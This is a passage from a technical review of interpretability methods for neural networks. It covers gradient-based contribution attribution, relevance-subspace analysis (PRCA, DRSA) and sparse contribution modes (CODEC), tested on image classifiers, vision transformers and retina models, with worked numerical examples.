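Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros for each word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes the zero baseline as often pathological. Black pixels can themselves be features of an image, and a path from zero may begin far from any training example, where training did not constrain the gradients. An average input is closer to the data but can still be highly atypical.

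The choice is harder for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next word never learn to treat a vector of zeros, or the padding that fills out short texts, as missing information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked words, so it learned to treat the mask symbol as missing information. Most language models have no equivalent symbol.

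### Choosing one output

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 logits, so its contributions again form a three-dimensional array like the one Sanger had to slice. Melander and colleagues, who decompose contributions into sparse modes, avoid the extra dimension by using only the logit of the network's top-ranked class as the target for each image. Their code also supports two other targets: the sum of the top few logits and the entropy of the outputs, which measures the network's uncertainty.

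The top logit belongs to different classes on different images, so the weights are no longer constant within a column. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of 1 on every image, with weights of 3 to "panda" and −2 to "violin". Its contribution to the top logit is 3 on every image the network classifies as a panda and −2 on every image it classifies as a violin. The column separates the two classes perfectly, although the unit responds identically to both. Sanger's sign put the correct answer into the data in much the same way, but the top logit puts in the network's own answer, as Bullinaria's variant does. Using the same logit for every image avoids the problem.

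Contributions to a single logit can also give a misleading picture of how a unit affects the decision. If a unit adds 2 to the "panda" logit and 3 to the "bear" logit, it raises the score for "panda" but favors "bear" over "panda". Its contribution to the difference between the logits, "panda" minus "bear", is −1. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each unit's average contribution across all classes. Melander and colleagues used the difference between the top two logits and found contributions about as sparse as before, but this doesn't establish that the same units mattered.

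### Small circuits in a model of the retina

*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) uses conductance to explain how a three-layer network reproduces the behaviour of a salamander's retina. The network was trained on recordings made while the retina viewed natural scenes, and it learned to predict the firing of ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. Without further training, it also reproduced several well-known responses to artificial stimuli.

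The researchers used a blank, zero-contrast stimulus as the baseline and assumed that it produced no firing, so the contributions added up to the whole response. They measured each first-layer unit before its ReLU. This choice doesn't affect the conductance, because the chain rule gives the same product on either side of the ReLU. But it does make conductance identical to hidden-layer interpolation, because the values before the first ReLU are a linear function of the stimulus. Each contribution was the stimulus as filtered by the unit, multiplied by an effective weight, which is the average gradient along the path. This has the same form as Sanger's weight times activation, except that the weight depends on the stimulus.

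The first layer had eight types of unit at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. When a flash fills the whole visual field, every unit of a type receives the same stimulus, so the researchers added up the effective weights within each type, which left eight contributions. For a moving bar, they added along one dimension, which left 288. They then built a reduced model from only the types with large contributions. In the table, ON units respond more strongly to increases in light and OFF units to decreases.

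| Known response | Circuit in the reduced model |
|---|---|
| A burst when one flash in a regular series is missing | One OFF and two ON types |
| Earlier firing to stronger dimming | A fast OFF type excites, then a slow ON type inhibits |
| A burst at a fixed delay after a moving bar reverses | Two types, one of which cuts the burst short |
| Firing that keeps up with a moving bar despite delays in the retina | One type excites, and another inhibits the trailing edge |

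The circuits for the last three responses broadly matched explanations neuroscientists had already proposed, but the circuit for the first was new. In that response, the burst comes later when the flashes are further apart. An earlier two-pathway model could delay the start of the burst but not its peak. In the reduced model, one ON type combines several recent flashes and contributes most when they come in quick succession. The other responds only to the last flash and contributes later, so the peak moves as the balance between the two types changes.

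Fixed weights could not have produced the burst in response to the reversing bar, because the activity of the most important type of unit cancelled out across positions at that time. The effective weights rapidly changed sign as the later layers responded, and the contributions then added up to a burst.

A follow-up by Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), suggests that the details are less certain than the general method. It again found three important types behind the missing-flash burst, but two were OFF and one was ON. It also revised the account of earlier firing, finding that excitation and delayed inhibition occur within both the ON and OFF pathways, which fits the drug experiments better. Still, a reduced model with only these three types reproduced the main features of the burst. The model's units also correlated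 with separately recorded retinal cells about as well as the best-matched recorded cells correlated with each other. The circuits are therefore good hypotheses about the retina, though neither study tested them by silencing the corresponding cells.

Tanaka and colleagues didn't need principal component analysis, because the regularity of their stimuli already reduced the 10,368 contributions to a few. For less regular stimuli, they suggested applying principal component analysis to the contributions over time, which would be close to Sanger's original procedure.

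### Computing costs

Activation times gradient needs one forward and one backward pass per input, while integrated gradients needs one of each for every step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the contributions within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps if the error is larger. Melander and colleagues use ten steps, so checking the sum is especially worthwhile with their settings.

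On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, integrated gradients took about 4.1 hours to process 50,000 images across 16 layers on one graphics processor, or 293 milliseconds per image. Multiplying the activation by a normalised gradient took 1.3 hours, or 93 milliseconds per image. Integrated gradients therefore took only about three times as long, despite using ten steps.

The gap was wider on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters. On several older processors, the gradient product took about 0.72 seconds for a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and integrated gradients took about 8 seconds. At those speeds, 50,000 texts would take about 10 hours with the gradient product and 4.6 days with integrated gradients. Melander and colleagues found that run time grew slowly with text length, and they extrapolate from this to project only 1 and 11 seconds for texts of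 4,096 tokens. These projections may be too low if fixed overheads dominated the shorter runs.

Conductance needs fewer forward passes than hidden-layer interpolation when the analyst wants every layer, because it uses the same path through input space for all of them instead of a new path for each. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, reports the same difference for two closely related methods. With ten steps and 16 layers, a single path takes 10 forward passes per input instead of 160.

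## Choosing components by relevance instead of variance

Gradients extend contributions to deep networks, but principal component analysis still ranks components by variance, which can be a poor guide to their effect on the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) examined the activations of GPT-2, a language model whose layers pass along vectors of 768 numbers. After the third block of layers, two directions held 90% of the variance, yet keeping only those two ruined the model's text predictions.

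Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, maximise relevance instead of variance. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the directions in a layer that add most to an output on average. They use "relevance" to mean the contribution of either a unit or a direction.

### Relevance along a direction

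For each input, PRCA uses an activation vector **a**, which lists the activations in one layer, and a context vector **c**, which lists how strongly the output responds to each activation. Unit j's contribution is aⱼcⱼ. This contribution is activation times gradient if **c** is the gradient, and an integrated gradient if **c** is the average gradient on a straight path from zero. When the later layers are linear, **c** is the vector of output weights.

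Now take a direction **u** of length 1. The part of **a** that lies along **u** is (**u**·**a**)**u**. Multiplying its entries by those of **c** and adding them up gives

relevance along **u** = (**u**·**a**)(**u**·**c**)

If **u** points along a single unit's axis, its relevance is that unit's contribution. The relevances of a full set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to **a**·**c**, the sum of all the units' contributions, so changing the axes preserves completeness.

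The average relevance over many inputs is **u**ᵀE[**ac**ᵀ]**u**, where E stands for the average and the matrix holds the average of aᵢcⱼ for every pair of units. Transposing the matrix doesn't change this number, so it also equals ½**u**ᵀΣ**u**, with

Σ = E[**ac**ᵀ + **ca**ᵀ]

This Σ is symmetric, so the derivation in the background section applies with Σ in place of the covariance matrix. The best direction satisfies Σ**u** = λ**u** for the largest eigenvalue λ, and its average relevance is λ/2. The analyst collects **a** and **c** for many inputs, averages the products to get Σ, and keeps as many top eigenvectors as desired.

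Unlike a covariance matrix, Σ can have negative eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors are directions that lower the output on average. The eigenvalues sum to twice the average total relevance, so if some are negative, the positive ones sum to more than that.

Chormai and colleagues also show that when **c** equals **a**, PRCA reduces to uncentred principal component analysis, which doesn't subtract the mean of each column first. The relevance along **u** is then (**u**·**a**)² and Σ is 2E[**aa**ᵀ], whose eigenvectors are the uncentred components. The first component reflects the mean as well as the spread around it. With ReLU activations, which are never negative, it often lies close to the mean activation vector.

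### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One source of context vectors is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the value of the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose unit k has relevance Rₖ and total input zₖ. In the simplest version, each unit j in the layer below receives a share of Rₖ equal to its share of zₖ:

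Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

Dividing Rⱼ by aⱼ gives the context value cⱼ. An active ReLU's activation equals its total input zₖ, so Rₖ/zₖ is that unit's context value cₖ. The rule then becomes cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, where the sum is over the active units k. Backpropagation computes gradients the same way, so in a ReLU network the simplest version of the rule gives each unit's activation times its gradient.

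A common variant multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares, which reduces the influence of opposing contributions. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, no bias, and two positive activations below it that contribute 3 and −1 to its total input. The simplest rule gives them relevances of 3 and −1. With γ = 0.5, the contribution of 3 becomes 4.5, and the relevances become 2.57 and −0.57, which still add up to 2.

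On VGG16, an image classifier, Chormai and colleagues set γ to 0 in all the layers above the one they analysed. They used larger values only from that layer down to the pixels. By the algebra above, their context vectors should therefore be essentially gradients, apart from any special treatment of pooling layers.

The choice of context vector may matter more in language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored several ways of identifying the parts of a model that produce a behaviour (higher is better). On addition, integrated gradients scored 1.20 and a version of relevance propagation for transformers scored 1.19, but activation times gradient scored only 0.14. A method that learns which parts to keep scored 1.89, better than all of them.

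### High average or large variation

PRCA selects components by average relevance, while principal component analysis of contributions selects them by variance. Suppose one unit contributes 3 on every input, and another contributes 5 on half of the inputs and −5 on the rest. The first unit has a high average contribution and no variance, so PRCA can give it a large loading but principal component analysis cannot. The second unit's contributions average zero, so it adds nothing to the average relevance, however much it changes the output.

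Which of these matters depends on the question. Someone who asks why a network recognises zebras may want to know what supports that answer on a typical zebra photograph, and an average over zebra photographs is suitable for this. Shultz and colleagues wanted to know how their networks told inputs apart, and an average over all the inputs would have hidden most of the differences they were looking for.

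A PRCA direction also lies in activation space, so an analyst can keep or remove it in the running network and observe the effect on later layers. A component of contributions describes activations already multiplied by the context vector, so removing it from the activations takes an extra step.

### When the later layers are linear

The method is easiest to understand when **c** is a fixed weight vector **w**. If **m** is the mean activation vector, the average relevance along **u** is (**u**·**m**)(**u**·**w**), and Σ is **mw**ᵀ + **wm**ᵀ. Σ depends on the activations only through their mean, so their variances and correlations don't affect it.

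The best **u** has to point towards both **m** and **w**. It lies halfway between them, in the direction of **m**/|**m**| + **w**/|**w**|, where the bars denote length. Its average relevance is

½(|**m**||**w**| + **m**·**w**)

The layer's total average relevance is **m**·**w**, which is at most |**m**||**w**|. The top direction therefore has more relevance than the whole layer unless **m** and **w** point the same way. The second direction is the difference between the normalised **m** and **w**. Its average relevance is −½(|**m**||**w**| − **m**·**w**), so the two directions' relevances add up to the total. Every direction at right angles to both **m** and **w** has an average relevance of zero.

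For example, take two hidden units with mean activations of 0.8 and 0.6 and output weights of 5 and 0. The total average relevance is 4, all of it from unit 1. The top direction has a relevance of 4.5, with loadings of 0.95 on unit 1 and 0.32 on unit 2, even though unit 2 has no connection to the output. The other direction has a relevance of −0.5.

So in the linear case PRCA finds at most one direction with positive relevance, no matter how many distinct patterns the layer contains. It can find more only when the context vector varies between inputs, as it does in the earlier layers of a deep network.

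PRCA doesn't solve the cancellation problem either. In the earlier example with output weights of 3, −3 and 1, the first two units always cancel and the output follows the third. All three mean activations are 0.5, so the total average relevance is 0.5. The top direction has loadings of 0.84, −0.07 and 0.54 and a relevance of 2.14, more than four times the total. Most of that comes from unit 1, because the direction almost leaves out the unit that cancels it. Keeping only this direction would change the outputs for patterns B and C from 0 and 1 to about 2.5 and 1.8, which reverses their order.

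### Testing directions by removing image patches

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on image classifiers. They took 500 training images for each of 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recorded the activations at 20 random positions in each image. This gave 10,000 activation vectors per class, each paired with a context vector for that class's logit. They found the top direction for each class separately.

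To score a direction, they traced its relevance back to the pixels of each new image, producing a heatmap. They then removed square patches from the image, starting with the most relevant, and filled each gap from its surroundings. If the heatmap marks the parts of the image that the network depends on, the network's output for the class falls quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that output against the number of patches removed, so a lower score is better.

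The table compares PRCA with a random direction, the first uncentred principal component of the activations, and the full layer. The Shapley rows use contributions averaged over different orders for switching units on. Versions A and B of VGG16 are separately trained copies.

| Network and source of contributions | Random | Ordinary component | PRCA | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (A), relevance propagation | 9.28 | 7.92 | 5.36 | 5.97 |
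| VGG16 (B), relevance propagation | 8.22 | 6.45 | 4.91 | 4.98 |
| NFNet-F0, relevance propagation | 5.46 | 6.64 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| VGG16 (A), Shapley | 8.82 | 6.07 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| VGG16 (B), Shapley | 8.06 | 5.85 | 5.56 | 4.98 |
| ResNet18, relevance propagation | 4.81 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

PRCA clearly outperforms the ordinary component in the first three rows, where the error bars are at most 0.30. On NFNet-F0, a more recent classifier, the ordinary component does worse than a random direction. Its average relevance is −2.22, so the largest component of the activations tends to reduce the correct class's score. With Shapley values, PRCA's lead is only about as large as the error bars.

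The lead is smallest on ResNet18, at 3.80 against 3.89, with error bars of up to 0.42. This test was less precise because it used only seven classes of scenes, from another dataset, Places365. The choice of layer probably also helps explain the small lead. Chormai and colleagues analysed the last convolutional stage of ResNet18, after which the network only averages over positions and applies one weight per channel. In this linear case, the PRCA direction lies halfway between the mean activation and the class's weights. The first uncentred component probably lies near the mean as well, so the two directions may be similar.

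On VGG16 with relevance propagation, one PRCA direction scored better than the full 512-dimensional layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full layer also contains inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant parts of the image. They found that the top direction in version A had an average relevance of 13.63, compared with 11.47 for the whole layer and 1.81 for the ordinary principal component. But in the linear case, the top direction's relevance exceeds the whole layer's whenever the mean activation and the weights are not aligned, so the excess is weak evidence that the network has learned a separate inhibitory mechanism.

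The test also doesn't change the layer itself. It shows that a direction's heatmap covers parts of the image that the network's output depends on, but not that the network uses that direction.

### Several subspaces

A class usually has more than one source of evidence, so the paper's second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several orthogonal subspaces, each with its own share of the relevance. The main test used four subspaces, each with 128 dimensions for VGG16.

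DRSA sets negative relevances to zero and then averages in two stages. It first takes the square root of each subspace's mean squared relevance over the inputs. This favours subspaces that matter a lot on a few inputs. For example, relevances of 4 and 0 on two inputs give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. It then averages the square roots of these values across subspaces and squares the result. This favours an even division of relevance, since two subspaces with values of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. No formula gives the best subspaces, so the algorithm starts with random ones and improves them step by step, restoring the right angles between them each time. Chormai and colleagues ran it from three starting points and kept the best result.

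They adapted the patch test by removing patches according to all four heatmaps in parallel, so that lower scores are better. On version A of VGG16 with relevance propagation, DRSA scored 2.81. The same procedure with **a** in place of **c**, which ignores how the network responds, scored 3.20, and random subspaces scored 4.07. The context vectors helped, but the activations alone gave about 70% of the improvement over random subspaces. On NFNet-F0, DRSA and the activation-only version both scored 1.96.

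A more practical test used a known flaw in VGG16. Many training images of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, and the network had learned to treat the watermark as evidence for "carton". One of the four DRSA subspaces for this class responded to it. If we pick one image with the watermark and one without at random, that subspace's relevance is higher for the watermarked image 91% of the time. The figure was 84% for the best cluster from an earlier method, which groups whole heatmaps.

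The researchers then added watermarks to a quarter of the images from four similar classes, such as "crate" and "envelope", which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's above-average relevance from the "carton" logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but that requires knowing about the watermark and making the images. The subtraction result is better evidence than the heatmaps because changing the subspace's contribution reduced the network's errors, as expected.

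*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) applies the same idea outside classification. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two datasets are, and the paper uses relevance propagation to divide this distance among subspaces that each describe one way the data have shifted.

### A revision for copying part of a network

Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) later found a weakness in how PRCA ranks directions. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, they used PRCA to train small networks to copy a large one on a few classes. The small network imitates only the directions in each layer that matter for those classes. The researchers measured each direction's relevance to the margin between the network's top two choices.

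The original PRCA did badly at selecting these directions. When the researchers kept only the directions it ranked highest in a ResNet18 that classified cat breeds, accuracy was reasonable for two classes and close to zero for the others. Those two classes had much larger margins, so they disproportionately affected the average. Accuracy returned to its original level only after the researchers added directions with negative eigenvalues, which PRCA ranks last.

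Their revised version centres the activations and adds two terms to the objective. For a direction **u**, let g = **u**·**a** (after centring) and h = **u**·**c**. The method now maximises the average of

gh + g²/β + βh²

The first term is the relevance. The second is larger for directions along which the activations vary more, and the third is larger for directions to which the output is more sensitive. The constant β > 0 sets the balance, and values near zero give ordinary principal component analysis. The sum equals (g + βh/2)²/β + ¾βh², so it is never negative. With this version, about 100 directions were enough to restore the original accuracy on the cat images.

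Centring removes the relevance term if **c** is the same for every input, because g then averages to zero and so the average of gh is zero in every direction. This leaves a blend of the activations' variance and the weight vector. In this respect, the revised method is closer to the older analyses, which also describe differences between inputs.

The revision made a smaller difference to the finished networks. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues replaced the PRCA directions with ordinary principal components on six groups of classes. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on five groups, within the error bars, and rose by 2.0 points on the sixth. Ordinary components may do well here because the images came only from the classes of interest, which meant that much of the variance was already useful for telling those classes apart.

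### First components of a single image

Some heatmap methods apply principal component analysis to one image at a time. A convolutional layer's activations for an image form a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) projects this table onto its first singular vector, which corresponds to the first uncentred component, and displays the scores as a map. The method doesn't use gradients, and *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that it can't produce separate explanations for different classes.

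A variant called EigenGradCAM multiplies the activations by the gradient of a chosen class before finding the first component. This is closer to Sanger's method than PRCA is, because it finds the main pattern of variation in a table of contributions, with positions in place of input patterns. PyPI's *grad cam* library, which provides EigenGradCAM, describes the maps as cleaner than those of Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights each channel by its average gradient, but this is a judgement about appearance. Contributions from different channels can still cancel at each position, and because a component's sign is arbitrary, the software needs a rule for choosing which end to show as important.

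## Replacing principal components with sparse modes

PRCA ranks directions differently from principal component analysis, but its directions are still orthogonal. Nothing in a network's training requires the groups of units that work together to be orthogonal. Suppose three channels form two overlapping groups, P and Q. Channels 1 and 2 each contribute 1 to the output when P is active, and channels 2 and 3 each contribute 1 when Q is active. Channel 2 therefore contributes 2 when both groups are active.

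| Image | Active groups | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | P and Q | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds two components. The first has loadings of 0.41, 0.82 and 0.41 and accounts for 75% of the variance. The second has loadings of 0.71, 0 and −0.71 and accounts for the other 25%. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two groups and the second to their difference, so neither matches a single group. Images A and D have the same score on the second component, although neither group is active on A and both are active on D.

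The second component has a negative loading, even though the table contains no negative contributions, because principal components are at right angles to each other. This means that the products of any two components' loadings, unit by unit, add up to zero. Without negative loadings, that can happen only if no unit has a nonzero loading on both. So if the first component has positive loadings on every unit, all the later ones must mix positive and negative loadings.

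A layer also can't have more principal components than channels, so a layer with 256 channels can't have a separate component for each of 1,000 classes, even if the network uses a different combination of channels for each class.

### Factorising the effects of units

Non-negative matrix factorisation drops the requirement that components be at right angles and rules out negative loadings. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers by adding non-negative amounts of a few non-negative patterns. In the example, P and Q are the only two patterns that reproduce the table exactly, apart from their scale. Any other pair would have to be mixtures aP + bQ = (a, a + b, b), where a and b can't be negative because they are themselves entries in the pattern. Adding non-negative amounts of such a pair can't produce both image B, which is pure P, and image C, which is pure Q.

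Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, applied this technique to hidden units. To measure a hidden unit's effect on an output, they fixed the unit's activation at its average over the training data and calculated the root-mean-square change in the output. They measured each input's effect on each hidden unit in the same way. They rescaled both kinds of effect to run from 0 to 1 and put them in a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input and output. Factorising this table gives "tasks", each linking certain inputs to certain outputs through certain hidden units, which can be in different layers.

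To test the method on a problem with a known answer, the researchers first generated data from three independent networks. They trained a single network on all of it and recovered three tasks that mostly matched the original networks. Another network predicted the consumer price indices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of data. One of its tasks predicted the taro and radish indices mainly from the taro index one month and one year earlier.

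Watanabe and colleagues' table contains much less information than a contribution matrix. If the output is linear, fixing a unit at its average activation changes the output by w(a − ā). The root-mean-square of this change is the standard deviation of the unit's contribution. It omits the contribution's sign and which inputs the unit acted on, so two hidden units that are never active together can belong to the same task. Watanabe and colleagues also had to choose the number of tasks by hand.

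### From contributions to modes

Melander and colleagues' method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), keeps a separate record for every input. They tested it mainly on ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

The paper starts with each hidden unit's integrated-gradient contribution to the image's top logit. It sums these contributions over all positions in each channel, giving one number per channel and image, and then keeps only the positive part. The order of these two steps matters. If a channel contributes 5 in one place and −4 in another, summing first gives 1, while removing the negative part first gives 5. The paper's formula for channel contributions sums first, but its description of a later vision transformer experiment separates positive and negative contributions first.

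The next stage trains a sparse autoencoder on the table of contributions from one layer. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an intermediate code. *Position* (2025) explains that autoencoders traditionally compress data by using a code with fewer numbers than the input. A sparse autoencoder can have a longer code, but only a few of its numbers may be non-zero at a time. *PhysSAE* (2026) used a code of 512 numbers for 128 hidden units, and notes that the extra numbers let the autoencoder separate features that share units.

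In CODEC, each entry of the code corresponds to a mode, a list of non-negative weightings on the channels. If **m**₁ to **m**ₖ are the modes and z₁ to zₖ are their strengths on one image, the reconstructed contributions are

**ĉ** = z₁**m**₁ + z₂**m**₂ + … + zₖ**m**ₖ

The collection of modes, called the dictionary, contained three times as many modes as there were channels. Training adjusts the modes and the encoder that calculates their strengths to minimise the squared difference between **ĉ** and the true contributions. A small penalty on the weightings discourages modes that involve many channels.

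The encoder passes each strength through a sigmoid and then sets anything below 0.9 to zero. Each mode is therefore either off or has a strength between 0.9 and 1, whereas a component score can take any value. If the same group of channels contributes twice as much on one image as on another, the autoencoder has to represent the difference by switching on additional or different modes.

The reconstructions accounted for about 85% of the variance on average across layers (R² = 0.85), compared with 84% for activations. Principal component analysis would reconstruct the contributions perfectly if it kept every component, so this result is useful only because CODEC describes each image with a small part of its dictionary. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to the standard 0.9 was one of the few changes that noticeably affected R².

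### What the contributions look like in ResNet-50

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and they became sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index, which for *d* channels is

(√d − L₁/L₂) / (√d − 1)

L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel is non-zero. With four channels, for example, values of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.74. Contributions can be sparser than activations because a channel makes a large contribution only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it.

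The researchers conclude that only a small subset of channels is functionally relevant to each classification. This may be too strong for the early layers, where channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions. These partly cancel when added up, so a channel with a small total may still have large contributions at individual positions. In later layers, the positive and negative contributions became less correlated, as channels increasingly specialised in either raising or lowering the output.

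Melander and colleagues then averaged the contributions over the images in each class and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The number of components needed to reach 95% of the variance grew with depth for both activations and contributions, and was higher for contributions. This is a problem for summaries with two or three components. If a layer had 100 equally large components, the first three would hold only 3% of the variance. Four components were enough for Shultz and colleagues' arithmetic network, which had only a few distinctions to make. Single images probably need even more components than class averages, because averaging removes most of the variation within classes.

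Some of the extra components may come from the choice of target. As in the earlier example of pandas and violins, contributions to the top logit can differ between classes even when the activations don't. Repeating the analysis with a single fixed logit would show how much of the increase remains.

### Matching modes to classes

To find out what the modes represented, the researchers correlated each mode's strength over the 50,000 images with a label that was 1 for images of a given class and 0 for all others. Contribution modes matched classes better than single channels did. They also did better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers.

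The match is more impressive because the autoencoder was trained without class labels. But the contributions indirectly contained label information, because they depended on the class ResNet-50 ranked first, which is usually the correct one. The comparison with single channels is fairer, since their contributions have the same advantage.

The matches could also be fairly loose. Melander and colleagues counted a mode as related to a class if their correlation exceeded 0.2. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images, so an on/off mode could reach 0.2 by being active on all 50 and on about 1,170 images of other classes. Such a mode would help to recognise the class but would be far from specific to it.

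Some modes seem to represent parts or materials. When the researchers traced two violin-related modes from layer 7 back to the pixels, the highlighted areas included shiny wood and hands, and the same features appeared in images from other classes.

Principal component analysis gives the same components every time, apart from reversed signs and ties, but a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and can settle on a different dictionary each time. Melander and colleagues found that their results barely changed with the random seed, but for this comparison they added together all the modes related to each class, so the individual modes could have changed while the sum stayed the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for one type of autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations, only 11% of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds. Adding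 a penalty on the size of the coefficients raised this to 98%, so the problem depends heavily on the training objective.

### Removing the channels in a mode

Ablation gives stronger evidence than correlation because it changes the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the best-matching mode, removed its most heavily weighted channels and measured the change in accuracy. For the spider class "black widow", they used the two best modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could classify only black widows accurately.

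They repeated the comparison across all 1,000 classes. Channels chosen from contribution modes affected the target class more selectively than channels chosen from activation modes, and fewer of them were needed to eliminate it. The advantage increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

The same approach worked for a broader category. The researchers summed every mode whose correlation with dogs in general was above 0.2. Removing the resulting channels in layers 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so the separation of "dog" into smaller modes may be due as much to the autoencoder as to ResNet-50.

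These experiments are good evidence that contributions identify important channels more reliably than activations do, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder helps. A simpler method would average each channel's contributions over images of black widows and remove the channels with the highest averages. For pandas, the best mode had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions, so the two methods would probably choose many of the same channels. A direct comparison would show what the modes add. The test images also came from the validation set used to find the modes, so the effects could be somewhat smaller on new photographs.

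### Combinations of modes in the retina

Natural scenes are less regular than the flashes and moving bars that Tanaka and colleagues used, and different combinations of cell types may matter from moment to moment. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to similar three-layer models of the retina, with eight cell types in each of the first two layers and between 4 and 17 ganglion cells as outputs.

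They needed a single target for the whole population of ganglion cells and chose surprisal, which measures how unusual the combined response is. Surprisal increases with the response's distance from the average, after allowing for how the cells normally vary together. A positive contribution therefore makes the response more unusual, but this doesn't always mean more firing, because surprisal can also rise when a cell that normally fires falls silent.

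Different modes were active at different times, and the ganglion cells fell into three clusters based on which modes were active when they fired. Modes from the first and second layers gave very similar clusters. The researchers also calculated each cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the gradient of its response with respect to the stimulus. This gradient shows what pattern of light would most increase the cell's firing at that moment. A single mode could produce similar receptive fields in different cells. When several modes were active together, the receptive field changed with the combination, ranging from the familiar centre with an opposing surround to oriented or textured patterns.

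This is a plausible account of why a cell's receptive field changes during a natural scene. Melander and colleagues present the modes as hypotheses to test in experiments, because their results come from a model of the retina and they did not manipulate real cells.

### A weaker result in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks. They used it at three places in each block: the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the hidden units of the MLP, a small feed-forward network; and the token vectors at the end of the block. They treated each entry of a vector as a channel and summed its contributions over all the tokens.

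Contributions were again generally sparser than activations. But for token vectors and attention outputs, activation modes matched the image classes better than contribution modes, the opposite of the result in ResNet-50. Using the top-ranked class as the target evidently doesn't guarantee a better match from contribution modes.

Contribution modes did better than activation modes in ablation tests. In token vectors, removing channels chosen from contribution modes damaged the target class more than a random other class, particularly in the late layers. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels chosen from activation modes damaged other classes more than the target. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active channels there may represent a class while reducing its score. The modes that best matched the labels were not the best at identifying the channels the network needed,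 so a close match to labels is a poor substitute for ablation.

The effects were smaller than in ResNet-50, partly because each block adds its output to the token vectors and leaves the earlier information in place. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer reduced performance by only about 10%, so removing a few of its channels could have only a small effect. In the last few layers, the attention modes had roughly half the effect of removing the whole layer. There is also less evidence, with six trials per layer, each using ten target classes and ten images per class.

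Summing over tokens may be unsuitable for transformers, as the researchers acknowledge, and numerical error may be another factor. Melander and colleagues used ten integration steps. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), used 512 on a ViT-B model. For one class in the follow-up, the average contributions missed the correct total by 1.8% with 128 steps and by 0.2% with 512.

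### Leaving out negative contributions

The largest limitation of the published modes is that they describe only positive contributions. The earlier example with output weights of 3, −3 and 1 shows what can go wrong. Units 1 and 2 always cancel, so the output follows unit 3. Keeping only the positive contributions removes unit 2 from the table:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum of positive contributions | Actual z |
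|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder could describe this table perfectly with one mode for unit 1 and another for unit 3. Unit 1's mode would look three times as important, although turning on units 1 and 2 together has no effect on the output. Principal component analysis also gives the cancelling pair most of the variance, but its opposite loadings show the cancellation, so the non-negative modes are more misleading in this case, even though they are easier to read.

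The positive contributions also no longer add up to the output, so at this stage CODEC loses the completeness that integrated gradients provides. Melander and colleagues suggest including negative contributions in future work. An analyst could keep the table non-negative by giving each channel two columns, one for the positive part and one for the size of the negative part. A mode could then include both channels that support an answer and channels that oppose it.

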